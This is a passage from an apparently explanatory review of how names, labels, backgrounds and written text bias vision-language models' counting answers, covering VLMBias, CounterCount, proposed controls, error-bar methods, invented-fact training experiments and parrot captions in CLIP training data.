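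The cause of this is less clear. For boards with a missing piece, the neutral question already names the game, as in "How many chess pieces are there on this board?", or "xiangqi pieces" for Chinese chess. The researchers' two examples of rewording are about shoes and Sudoku, so the reader cannot tell what they added to the chess questions. For the other half of the boards, where they had swapped one piece for another, the neutral question asks about a type of piece, such as knights, so the rewording may have added the name of the game. Because the result depends so heavily on one domain, it would be more convincing with the exact questions.

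The flags are a better test because the neutral question, "How many stars are there on this flag?", does not name the country, so adding the name is a real change. The two models together gave 68 correct answers out of 480 without the country's name and 36 with it. Correct answers therefore fell by 32, and answers giving the usual count rose by the same number, as the presumed steps predict. The 480 answers come from only 40 altered flags, each shown at three sizes and with two questions to two models, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

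The animal test could not have shown a true label lowering accuracy, because Sonnet 3.7 had no correct answers without the label and o4-mini had only one out of 546. This is called a floor effect, meaning that the score is already too low to fall noticeably. The same is nearly true of game boards and logos.

For logos, adding the brand's name to the question made almost no measurable difference, and the bias rate even fell slightly. This domain includes the four-striped Adidas shoe, the paper's standard example of the problem. The models already gave the usual number for 93% of the logos without the name, so the bias rate had little room to rise, and the name may still influence the answer.

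### A benchmark where the name made no difference

A fairer test of names would use pictures that models get right about half the time. The benchmark that Alzahrani, Alshanqiti and colleagues (2026) built in *CounterCount* happens to do this. They objected that VLMBias covers few kinds of alteration, that many of its questions involve large numbers, and that some of its images consist of geometric shapes, which VLMs find hard to count anyway. These features make it difficult to separate the influence of a remembered fact from ordinary trouble with counting.

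CounterCount has 554 pairs of synthetic images. Each pair shows the same subject in the same scene, but the number of one part differs. For example, a parrot has two legs in one image and four in the other, and a car has four wheels in one and six in the other. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, including mammals, buildings, food, flags and logos. In many pairs, the counts differ by more than one, as with a giraffe that has five heads.

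Each model answers in two formats. In the open format, it completes a sentence with a number and the name of the part. In the multiple-choice format, it picks from the correct count, the usual count and two other numbers.

Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Fourteen of them were open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the researchers left reasoning modes off except in a separate test. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones, so the altered images are evidently not ambiguous. The human scores are based on the majority answer of 25 people per image, so an individual would probably do a little worse.

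In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual count. A model that picked wrong options at random in the multiple-choice format would give the usual count in only a third of its errors. Miscounting by one is also a weaker explanation here than in VLMBias, because a model that miscounts a five-headed giraffe's heads by one will answer "4" or "6", not the usual "1".

The standard CounterCount question names the subject, as in "How many legs does this parrot have?" To test whether the name was causing the errors, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced it with a general term and changed nothing else in the question. They used "this animal" for a parrot, "this object" for a car and "this character" for a cartoon character. This reverses the VLMBias experiment. If names push models towards the usual number, removing them should raise accuracy and lower the bias rate.

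Neither changed in either format. Accuracy was near 50%, which left room for a rise, so a floor effect cannot be the reason. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models' bias comes from what they recognise in the picture. For example, a model that recognises a parrot is biased towards answering "two legs", whatever word the question uses for the bird.

Another of their experiments fits this view. They blurred the visual context around the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, and accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. Changing the name, by contrast, had no effect. The gain is modest, and blurring also removes clutter, so weaker recognition may not account for all of it. The researchers had also picked the blur strength that gave the best accuracy on one of their models. Still, Vo and colleagues found a larger gain when they removed the backgrounds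 of their pictures.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

VLMBias and CounterCount disagree less than they seem to. Both include animals and logos, and names made no clear difference for these categories in either benchmark, although the VLMBias results for animals could not have shown one. Names did make a clear difference for flags and chess pieces in VLMBias, but CounterCount has no chessboards, and only 35 of its 554 pairs are flags.

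An effect on flags could easily disappear in an average over all categories. Suppose that names lower accuracy on flags by 6.67 points, as they did in VLMBias, and have no effect in the other 16 categories. Accuracy over all the pairs would then fall by 6.67 × 35/554, or about 0.4 points. Alzahrani and colleagues present the naming result as a chart of averages over all models, where a difference that small would look like no change.

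Flags and chess pieces may be special because they involve larger numbers. The US flag has 13 stripes and a chess game starts with 32 pieces, whereas CounterCount mostly asks about small numbers of legs, wheels or eyes. A model that can't reliably tell 31 pieces from 32 may default to the usual number, and the name of the game may make this more likely. The same pattern appeared in the tests with "FAKE" and "REAL", where written words changed many answers about pictures that provided little evidence. This explanation seems plausible, but neither team checked whether the effect of a name grows with the number of items.

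Reasoning could also explain part of the difference. In VLMBias, adding a name reduced o4-mini's accuracy three times as much as that of Sonnet 3.7, the only model in that experiment that did not reason at length. Outside the chess boards, Sonnet 3.7 lost an average of only 1.7 points, mostly on flags and illusions. If the CounterCount models behave like Sonnet 3.7 when their reasoning is off, a large effect was unlikely. Alzahrani and colleagues did turn reasoning on for four models and found that it made them rely more on the picture, but they used only the standard question, which includes the name. The CounterCount naming test has not yet been run on reasoning models.

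Newer models may be less sensitive to names. The two naming experiments have no model in common, so there is little evidence for or against this. An average over 16 models could also hide that some improve without the name while others get worse.

The general words in CounterCount do not remove every verbal clue either. The question still includes the name of the part, which sometimes reveals the subject. "How many red cheeks does this character have?" points to Pikachu almost as well as the name would. For most questions this hardly matters, since "legs" or "eyes" could belong to many animals, although these words may themselves suggest a usual number.

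The best-supported explanation is that the models had already recognised the subject. In VLMBias they identified every subject in the unaltered pictures. If recognising a shoe as an Adidas shoe is enough to bring up "three stripes", the word "Adidas" gives the model no new information. This accounts for the lack of change in CounterCount and the small effect on logos in VLMBias. If this explanation is right, a name should matter more when the model cannot identify the subject from the picture alone, for example when only the stripes are visible.

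However, recognition cannot fully explain why names lead to wrong answers. The models recognised unaltered flags and chessboards as reliably as everything else, yet names still reduced the number of correct answers on those images. A name must therefore be able to strengthen a remembered fact that the picture has already triggered, at least for some models and some tasks.

These results do not show where the models learned the facts, because both naming experiments test only what triggers a remembered number. A model could recognise a parrot by sight and then apply a fact it learned from sentences about birds, so the lack of change in CounterCount is not evidence against the text corpus as the source.

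## Which controls separate cues carried by the image from cues carried by text?

A label in a picture can lower accuracy for reasons that have nothing to do with a remembered number. For the four-striped shoe with the title "Adidas", there are five main explanations:

- A fact from the text-only corpus. The name brings up three stripes because the language backbone learned that number from sentences.
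- An association from the image-caption corpus. The name brings up the look of the three-striped shoes in captioned photographs.
- A visual memory of the usual object. The model learned from images what these shoes look like, and the sight of the shoe brings up three stripes. A name could still do harm by making the model surer of what the picture shows.
- A habit of trusting written words. The label gives the model no number to copy, but extra weight on the name could strengthen a fact that the model has stored.
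- Distraction. The strip or its lettering makes the model count less well.

All five explanations fit the average drop of 4.49 points that Vo and colleagues measured, but they predict different results for other versions of the test. The table shows the change each would predict if it alone were true, compared with the same picture and question without a label. The predictions for trust in writing assume that the model also has a stored fact to strengthen.

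| What the model receives | Text-only fact | Caption association | Visual memory | Trust in writing | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the image | More "3" | More "3" | More "3" | More "3" | More errors of all kinds |
| Blank strip | No change | No change | No change | No change | More errors |
| Unrelated word or non-word | No change | No change | No change | Little change | More errors |
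| Name in the prompt | More "3" | More "3" | More "3" | No change | No change |
| True count in the image ("4 stripes") | Little change | Little change | Little change | More "4" | More errors |
| Brand's logo in the strip | More "3" | More "3" | More "3" | No change | More errors |
| Name in the image, shoe hidden except for its stripes | More "3" | More "3" | No change | Little change | More errors |
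| No image, name in the question | "3" | "3" | May not know | Not tested | Not tested |

The table's columns for the text-only fact and the caption association are identical because every control changes what the model receives when it answers, after both kinds of training have shaped the same weights. These controls can rule out distraction or measure how much the model relies on written words, but they cannot show whether it learned a fact from sentences or from captioned pictures.

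A label with a count that is neither true nor usual, such as "6 stripes", is a stricter test of whether a model relies on the label than the true count is, because the model will rarely answer "6" unless it copies the label. Writing the name in another language tests whether the effect depends on a familiar string of letters. If "Estados Unidos" above an altered US flag had the same effect as "United States", the English lettering would not be essential. This still would not show whether the model learned the fact from plain text or from captions, since both come in many languages.

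Vo and colleagues ran only one of these controls in full: putting the name in the prompt, which did about as much harm as putting it in the image. They did not test a strip that was blank or contained an unrelated word, a non-word, a translated name, the true count or a logo, and they did not ask the questions without an image. They removed the surroundings of their subjects, which is close to hiding the subject, but did not then add names. SCAM's clean photographs are equivalent to a blank strip because they keep the note and cover only the writing. Wang and colleagues pasted class names onto pictures but left open whether such text distracts a model through its meaning or only its appearance.

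### Two checks in the VLMBias data

The patterned grids test whether a model will follow an expectation that it cannot have memorised. Vo and colleagues drew grids ranging from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells. The cells hold dots or tally marks, with one mark in each cell at the edge of the grid and more in cells towards the centre, but a single cell breaks the pattern by one mark. When asked about that cell, the models gave the number that fit the pattern in 43.45% of answers and the right number in 22.44%. An answer that looks like a remembered fact can therefore come from the rest of the image.

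The figure probably overstates how often the models extended the pattern. The odd cell always differs from the pattern by one, so a miscount often gives the pattern's number. In a quarter of the grids, a square, triangle or star replaces one of the dots, and a model that counts every shape instead of only the dots gets the pattern's number without relying on the pattern. The bias rate was about twice as high, at 87.5%, for the five kinds of picture with a well-known number. Memory therefore probably matters a good deal too, though the tasks are too different to measure its effect by subtracting one rate from the other.

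The grids also happen to serve as a control for the typed names. Because the grids are invented, no name can bring up a stored fact about them. Yet when the researchers made their questions more specific, accuracy on the grids fell by 2.83 points and pattern-following answers rose by 4.17, with most of this change coming from o4-mini. On flags, accuracy fell by 6.67 points. If any such rewording lowers accuracy by as much as it did on the grids, the country's name accounts for only about 4 of those 6.67 points. This estimate is rough because the change on the grids amounts to 19 correct answers out of 672 and may be partly chance.

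Removing the backgrounds had a much larger effect than adding names. Vo and colleagues cut the photographed subjects out of their scenes and redrew the computer-made pictures with the surroundings removed or changed. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, from 17.05% to 38.14%, which is nearly five times the loss from the title strip. The wording did not change, so much of the bias must depend on the visual surroundings of the object being counted. The gain ranged from 12.29 points for o4-mini to 25.95 for Sonnet 3.7.

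The bias rate fell even further, from 75.70% to 35.12%, while other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. So only about half of the answers that changed from the usual number became correct. A separate test of LLaVA-OneVision, on pictures of animals with four or five legs, gave a similar result. Cropping the pictures to the legs lowered the bias rate on five-legged animals from 99.43% to 78.30%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 49.71% to 41.95%. The model must have begun to miscount ordinary animals, which it had got right by answering "4" almost every time.

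The background result shows that visual context triggers the usual answer, but not how the model learned that answer. An athlete's shoe could bring up a visual memory of three stripes or a sentence about Adidas. It would be useful to repeat the label test on the pictures without backgrounds. Accuracy on those pictures is 38%, high enough for a drop to show, and a name would add information that the model can no longer easily get from the rest of the image.

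### A worked calculation

Suppose that researchers show two models the same 200 altered pictures in four versions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Version of the picture | Model C: accuracy (%) | Model C: bias rate (%) | Model D: accuracy (%) | Model D: bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strip | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Blank strip | 39 | 45 | 33 | 46 |
| Strip with an unrelated word | 36 | 46 | 31 | 46 |
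| Strip with the subject's name | 30 | 55 | 30 | 47 |

Both models lose 10 points between the picture with no strip and the picture with the name. A test with only those two versions, like the one in VLMBias, would treat them as equally biased by the name. The other versions divide the loss into three parts:

- Layout (no strip minus blank strip): 1 point for Model C and 7 for Model D.
- Reading (blank strip minus unrelated word): 3 points for Model C and 2 for Model D.
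- The name's meaning (unrelated word minus name): 6 points for Model C and 1 for Model D.

The bias rates support this division. When the strip shows the name instead of an unrelated word, Model C's rate of usual answers rises by 9 points, with 6 coming from answers that had been correct and 3 from other errors. Model D's rate rises by only 1 point, so the strip mainly makes Model D worse at counting.

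A non-word control would divide the reading part further. If Model C scored 37% with a meaningless string such as "dapils", then 2 of the 3 points would come from having letters in the strip and 1 from the letters forming a real word.

The subtraction works only if the strips are identical except for the property being tested. The unrelated words need the same length, font and colour as the names, and there should be many of them, since a word like "tripod" suggests a number of its own. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, used a stricter control. For every image with a word on it, they made another with the same background but with the lettering scrambled into an unreadable texture of the same colour in the same place. A version of VLMBias with this texture in the strip would show how much harm marks cause even when they can't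 be read.

The findings of Gjølbye and colleagues also complicate the last step of the calculation, because a model that responds to a name's meaning may have learned that meaning from something other than language. They studied DINOv3, a family of vision encoders trained on images alone, without captions or labels. Words reach these encoders only as pixels in photographs that happen to contain writing. In a test of 60 country-capital pairs, the two largest DINOv3 encoders placed the partner among a word's ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,560 candidates, for 60% of the pairs. An untrained encoder did so for under 2%. In one of the large encoders, 35% of a brand name's nearest neighbours among other brands came from the same industry, compared with 18% in the untrained one.

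Many photographs of Adidas shoes presumably show the word "Adidas". An encoder might learn from these photographs to link the word with three stripes, without any sentence or caption. Gjølbye and colleagues did not test for such a link between a name and a count. Four older DINO encoders they tested captured almost no word meaning, so the possibility applies mainly to large, recent encoders.

### How many independent results are there?

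A few points of accuracy can easily be chance, so the parts of the calculation need error bars. The most useful method here is a paired test, which compares each picture with itself. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let d be a picture's score with the name minus its score with the unrelated word. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference over n pictures, following *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

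SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Model C got 72 of the 200 pictures right with the unrelated word and 60 with the name. If the name turned 16 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, and left the other 180 scores unchanged, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. The 6-point difference would be 2.7 times that, which would rarely happen by chance. With different pictures for the two versions, the standard error would be about 4.7 points, and the same difference could easily occur by chance. Pairing helps because some pictures are harder than others, and comparing each picture with itself removes that variation.

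Pairing does not solve the problem of near-duplicates. With three sizes and two wordings, every model gives six answers about each of the 464 VLMBias pictures, or 2,784 in all, and the six are not independent results. A model that misses the fourth stripe at 768 pixels will probably miss it at 1,152 pixels, and "Count the legs" is nearly the same question as "How many legs?" For groups of m answers with an average correlation of ρ between them, the clustered standard error in the same paper works out as:

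SE (clustered) = SE (independent) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the six answers per picture had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented but plausible value), the true standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times the one calculated by treating all answers as independent. At a correlation of 1, the 2,784 answers would provide no more information than 464 independent answers.

A common remedy is to estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole groups of answers at random, not single answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, groups repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups answers to all the paraphrases of a question.

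For a claim about names, the relevant sample size may be the number of names rather than the number of pictures. The logo domain has 207 images but only five brands, the flag domain has 20 flags, and the chess-piece domain has two games, Western and Chinese chess. More than half of the average loss from typed names comes from chess pieces, so that average depends largely on how two models respond to the names of two games. More pictures of the same boards would make the result more precise, but they would not show whether it holds for other names.

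Running many controls also raises the chance of a false positive. Nine controls on five models make 45 comparisons, and about two of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no control had any effect. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

A finding of no effect needs its own test, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets limits in advance for what counts as no meaningful change, then checks whether the result falls within them. It also compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. Both steps would clarify what Alzahrani and colleagues can conclude from finding that names made no difference in CounterCount.

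### Putting the image and the text in conflict

Four other studies made text and image disagree, or varied one while keeping the other fixed. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Selective Modality Shifting. Each case has a medical image, a typed report or set of notes, and a yes-or-no diagnosis. They kept the image and replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, then separately kept the text and replaced the image. They tested six open VLMs, two of them built for medicine, on 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans.

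Replacing the text turned right answers wrong far more often than replacing the image did. For Qwen2-VL on the chest X-rays, changing only the report turned more than 75% of right answers wrong (a negative flip rate above 0.75). Many of the models also performed adequately when given only the text but badly when given only the image.

A medical report often contains the diagnosis, so a swapped report is closer to SCAM's "taxi" note than to a subject label. Giving a radiologist's report more weight than the scan can also be reasonable. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), which reused the method in radiology, argues that it allows a causal interpretation. That seems right for the answers, since only one input changes at a time, but the method does not show what in training caused the habit. The same method could test names by placing "Adidas" and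 then "Nike" above one shoe, then one name above two different shoes.

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, put conflicting cues in the same image by using ASCII art, in which small characters form a large shape. They drew each of 100 negative words, such as "BAD", seven times, with fillings that ranged from solid blocks to lines of cheerful poetry. The models had to say whether each image was positive, neutral or negative. The large word was always negative, so a model that recognised it should have answered "negative". The table gives the share of correct answers.

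| Filling | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Qwen 72B (%) | Llama 3.2 90B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100 | 84 | 40 | 84 | 30 |
| Symbols such as $ and # | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random letters | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive emojis | 88 | 88 | 32 | 92 | 23 |
| Positive poems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

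The researchers interpret these results as a strong preference for text over visual patterns, which worsens as the text carries more meaning. GPT-4o's scores fit that interpretation. The other four models already scored zero with meaningless symbols, so meaning cannot explain their loss of accuracy. Breaking a solid shape into separate characters was enough to stop them from recognising the word, which we can see only from the steps that used meaningless fillings.

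The models' errors are more informative than their accuracy. With digits and letters, the models tended to answer "neutral", and with positive words and poems they mostly answered "positive". GPT-4o answered "positive" for 80% of the images made of positive words. Meaning therefore seems to determine which wrong answer a model gives, even where it may not be why the model misses the shape. Emojis are an exception, since they have a positive meaning but hardly interfered. The researchers suggest that the models treat emojis as part of the picture and not as text.

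*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) keeps the words the same and changes only their appearance. The researchers rendered 100 short sentences as images, each mixing praise and criticism, as in "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". They coloured either the positive or the negative words and asked four open VLMs for the overall sentiment, scoring positive answers as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1.

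Qwen2-VL's average score rose by up to 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, and fell by up to 0.48 when the negative words were red. The full range was 0.90 for this model, 0.52 for IDEFICS2, and 0.12 and 0.04 for two LLaVA models. These are the most extreme results from 36 colour schemes, so a typical colour would have a smaller effect. Still, a red title strip and a black one may not be equivalent, at least for some models. Red also has associations of its own, so changing the colour is not a purely visual change. A label experiment should therefore use one plain style for all its strips, or vary the style in the same way for every word.

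Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, kept the image, question and answer options fixed and varied an accompanying text. They compared five kinds of text with no text at all:

| Kind of text | True of the image? | Relevant to the question? | Which option it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | The correct one |
| Off-question | Yes | No | None |
| Contradictory | No | Yes | None |
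| Option-redirecting | No | Yes | One wrong option |
| Irrelevant | No | No | None |

The option-redirecting text never named the wrong option, but described things that would fit it. The researchers matched its length to the faithful text's, so length could not explain the difference. The option-redirecting text caused the largest losses of accuracy, up to 53.1%, and the errors were concentrated on the option it supported. Off-question text had smaller and less consistent effects. Lu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with words inside images.

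The title "Adidas" does not fit any row of this table. It is true of the image, and for a model that knows the brand, it supports the wrong option "3". Le and colleagues excluded texts that support an option without addressing the question, because they considered such support a superficial cue. A subject label is close to that excluded case, so their results don't show whether true names have an effect.

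### Teaching a model an invented fact

To separate the text-only corpus from captions, researchers have to control what the model learns. They could teach it an invented fact through text alone and then show it a picture that contradicts the fact. The experiment might use a set of invented shoe brands, one of them called Dorvane, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose a number of bars at random for each brand's logo, for example five for Dorvane.
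2. Write documents that mention the number, and train only the language backbone on them, with no pictures.
3. Ask without an image how many bars the Dorvane logo has, to check that the model has learned the fact.
4. Show the model a shoe with four bars and no label, then the same shoe with the label "Dorvane", and then with the name of another invented brand, whose logo has three bars according to the documents.

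If the label "Dorvane" moves answers towards "5" and the other name moves them towards "3", a fact learned from text alone can bias a count. The model has never been shown either logo, so it has no visual memory or caption association to draw on. The two labels should be about equally distracting, and neither contains a number to copy. Putting the names in the prompt as well would show whether it matters that the model receives them as pixels. That comparison needs care because VLMs often handle text in images worse than typed text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) also found this gap in a test of more than 30 models.

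A second group of models would learn the same brands from pictures showing five bars, with captions that give the name but never the number. If the labels then had a similar effect in both groups, we could not tell from a label effect alone which corpus a fact came from. If only the text-trained models showed the effect, the narrow reading of Vo and colleagues' claim would become much more plausible.

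The teaching step already has an established method. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) generated 10,000 documents for each false fact, such as news articles and textbook passages that take it for granted, and trained a model on them once. The documents do not need to look genuine. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B rated such documents as highly synthetic in most subject areas before this training, but still adopted the false beliefs when trained on them.

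No published study appears to have run the whole experiment. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*. They invented 100 people, each with a name, a three-digit favourite number, generated photographs and written descriptions. They then trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open VLM, on either the photographs or the descriptions and tested it on the other.

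After training on descriptions, the model named everyone correctly from new descriptions but only 35% of people from photographs. In the test most relevant to labels, the researchers taught it people's favourite numbers using only typed names. It could then give the number for a new photograph in 65% of cases if it had learned to recognise the people from photographs, but in only 5% if it had learned to recognise them from descriptions.

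A VLM can therefore learn a number from text and recall it on seeing a picture, provided it can recognise the subject by sight. The text-corpus explanation requires this ability for the Adidas shoe. However, Wen and colleagues never showed the model a picture that contradicted what it had learned. A photograph of a face does not show the person's favourite number, so the model did not have to choose between memory and visual evidence.

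How well facts transfer between pictures and text depends on the material. Wen and colleagues found that learning transferred better from pictures to text than from text to pictures. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) found the reverse for multiple-choice questions about everyday culture. Training on typed questions improved answers to picture questions, while training on picture questions improved answers to typed ones by only 1.18 to 8.60 points. Perhaps matching a face to a description is harder than applying a cultural fact to a picture.

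Typed questions may not reveal everything a model has learned from pictures. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), researchers used training images alone to teach facts to models that can generate both images and text. Many of these facts appeared in the images the models generated but not in their written answers. A model might therefore fail the no-image test on a fact that still affects how it interprets pictures.

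Even a clear result with Dorvane would show only that text can cause such a bias, not that it did so for Adidas. Another test by Wen and colleagues could be adapted to real brands. After the model had learned people's names, they retrained it with different names, using either photographs or descriptions. When the model had first learned from photographs, retraining it on descriptions hardly affected its answers about photographs. Researchers could similarly train a VLM on documents that say the Adidas logo has five stripes, then show it the four-striped shoe. If it still answered "3", that would suggest it had learned the number at least partly from images. An answer of "5" would be harder to interpret because the new documents could have overridden a fact learned from either source.

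## Did models learn to trust written words from image captions?

A model could learn to trust written words from captions that repeat the words in an image. If an image shows a book cover and its caption is the book's title, a CLIP-type model can match the two by reading, without recognising anything else in the picture. Lin, He and colleagues call such captions "parrot captions" in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023). Researchers have counted them and trained new models with and without them to measure their effect.

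### Why matching letters is enough

In each training step, CLIP has to pick out each image's own caption from all the captions in the batch. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for image i is:

L_i = −ln( e^(k·s_ii) / Σ_j e^(k·s_ij) )

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and k is the scaling factor. The fraction is the share of the score that goes to the right caption, so the loss is zero when that share is 100%. CLIP also computes the loss for matching each caption against all the images, and averages the two losses.

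In an invented batch of four image-caption pairs, a model that can read but cannot recognise objects gives a similarity of 0.30 when a caption repeats the words in an image, and 0.25 otherwise.

| Image | "Silent Harbour, paperback" | "Jazz Night poster" | "Oak Street sign" | "dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book cover with the title "Silent Harbour" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Poster with the words "Jazz Night" | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
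| Sign with the words "Oak Street" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Dog on a beach, no writing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With k at its maximum of 100, each of the first three images gives 98% of its score to the right caption, for a loss of 0.02. The picture of the dog gives 25% to every caption, for a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. The average is 0.36, compared with 1.39 for a model that cannot tell any of the captions apart. (The other direction gives the same result, because the table is symmetrical.)

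Reading alone has therefore removed about three-quarters of the loss. The pressure to improve on a pair is proportional to the share of the score still missing, which is 2% for the book cover and 75% for the dog, so the model now learns very little from the book cover about what a harbour looks like. A real batch has thousands of competing captions, so the right one needs a wider margin, but a distinctive title can provide it.

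Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested whether models learn to rely on text that appears in both an image and its captions. They added a different number to each image, in handwritten digits, and the same number to its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and used them to train a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models matched new images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than before the fine-tuning.

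When the numbers appeared only in the images, or only in the captions, CLIP's performance did not drop and VSE++'s dropped very little. In this experiment, writing in an image hurt performance only when the caption repeated it. The experiment is an extreme case, because a unique number is enough to match each image to its caption, while real captions repeat only some of the words in an image.

### How many captions do this?

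Lin and colleagues ran text-reading software on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web that many open CLIP-type models are trained on. They also ran it on the smaller Conceptual 12M.

| | LAION-2B | Conceptual 12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1,985,284,122 | 9,230,079 |
| Images containing text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words also in the image, exact match | 15.4% | 6.2% |
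| Caption words also in the image, fuzzy match | 30.5% | 16.8% |

Fuzzy matching allows for small spelling differences, because the software misreads some words. About a third of LAION-2B captions share at least one exact word with the text in their image. Some of those matches are presumably trivial, since the count includes words such as "the".

In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION's data by hand, which gives a better idea of how often the writing matters. In 20.7% of the pairs, only the writing in the image related to the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the writing and the rest of the picture matched the caption, and in 9.8% the image contained unrelated writing, such as the name of a website. So a model could match roughly 40% of the pairs at least partly by reading, and about half of those only by reading.

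### How filtering with CLIP selects parrot captions

Web captions are often unrelated to their images, so developers commonly discard image-caption pairs with low CLIP scores. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between an existing CLIP model's embeddings of the image and the caption. LAION-2B contains only pairs that scored above 0.28 with one of OpenAI's models.

This kind of filtering works well by the usual measures. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) introduced *DataComp*, a benchmark for comparing training sets. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores from a pool of 1.28 billion. A model trained on these pairs reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 45.9% for one trained on the whole pool.

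But a caption can also score highly because its words appear in the image. To measure this, Lin and colleagues erased the text from LAION-2B images and filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels. Erasing any part of an image might lower the score, so as a control they erased random patches of the same kind, placed where text appeared in other images.

| Version of the images | Mean CLIP score |
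|---|---|
| Images that never contained text | 0.3223 |
| Images with text, unchanged | 0.3358 |
| Random patches erased | 0.3260 |
| All text erased | 0.2974 |
| Random patches erased, sized for the repeated words only | 0.3341 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption erased | 0.2993 |

Erasing all the text lowered the score by 0.0384, and erasing random patches lowered it by 0.0098. The remaining 0.0286, about three-quarters of the drop, comes from the text. This is a large effect for CLIP because, at the maximum scaling factor, changing the similarity to one label by 0.0286 changes its odds against another by a factor of about 17. Erasing only the repeated words lowered the score almost as much as erasing all the text, although it damaged much less of the picture.

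The drop is probably larger here than it would be for web images in general, because these pairs had all passed LAION's filter with their text in place, and some would have failed without it. For example, a pair that scores 0.30 with its text would score about 0.27 after an average loss of 0.0286, which is below the threshold.

OpenAI's CLIP learned to read text in images from web captions. LAION then used CLIP to choose new image-caption pairs, which passed CLIP's bias toward images with readable text into the training data for later models. Captions in Conceptual 12M, which was filtered by fixed rules without CLIP scores, repeat less than half as many words from their images as captions in LAION-2B do, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

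Changing how the filter treats text can break the loop. Maini and colleagues' method, T-MARS, covers any text in an image with the surrounding colour before computing the CLIP score, drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores, and trains on the original images of the rest. On 64 million LAION pairs, this raised a model's ImageNet accuracy to 32.5%, from 26.3% without extra filtering. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 25.7%. In the sample of 500, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the writing matched the caption. It was imprecise, though, and also discarded 50 of the 96 in which both the writing and the picture matched.

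In *The Devil is in the Details*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method, computing the score on a mirror image. OpenAI did not train CLIP on mirrored pictures, so the model reads reversed writing badly but still recognises a reversed dog.

The ordinary CLIP score is still a standard baseline in research. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) calls it a very strong baseline that its own filter did not beat, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses the top-30% rule as the baseline for an AI agent that selects training data. Neither paper shows how companies choose data for their current VLMs. The Qwen Team, for instance, uses a model to rewrite many web captions. This could remove caption words that repeat text in the image, or add more of them if the model transcribes signs.

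### Training new models on selected captions

The counts and the removal test show that parrot captions are common and that CLIP responds to them. To find out whether training on such captions causes this response, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models from scratch on different parts of LAION-2B. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of one architecture after training on 3 million image-caption pairs from each part.

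| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4 |
| No text in the image | 22.8 |
| Text in every image | 7.1 |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 19.3 |
| At least 30% of caption words in the image | 3.1 |
| At least 80% of caption words in the image | 1.2 |
| Erasing the text lowers the CLIP score by at least 0.3 | 0.9 |

The fourth row is the most informative because every image in that subset contains text, yet the model did almost as well as one trained on a random sample. The damage comes from captions that repeat the text in the image, as in the experiment with numbers. The last row shows that the CLIP score can be a very poor measure of quality. That subset had a mean score of 0.376, well above LAION-2B's average, but the model trained on it was nearly useless.

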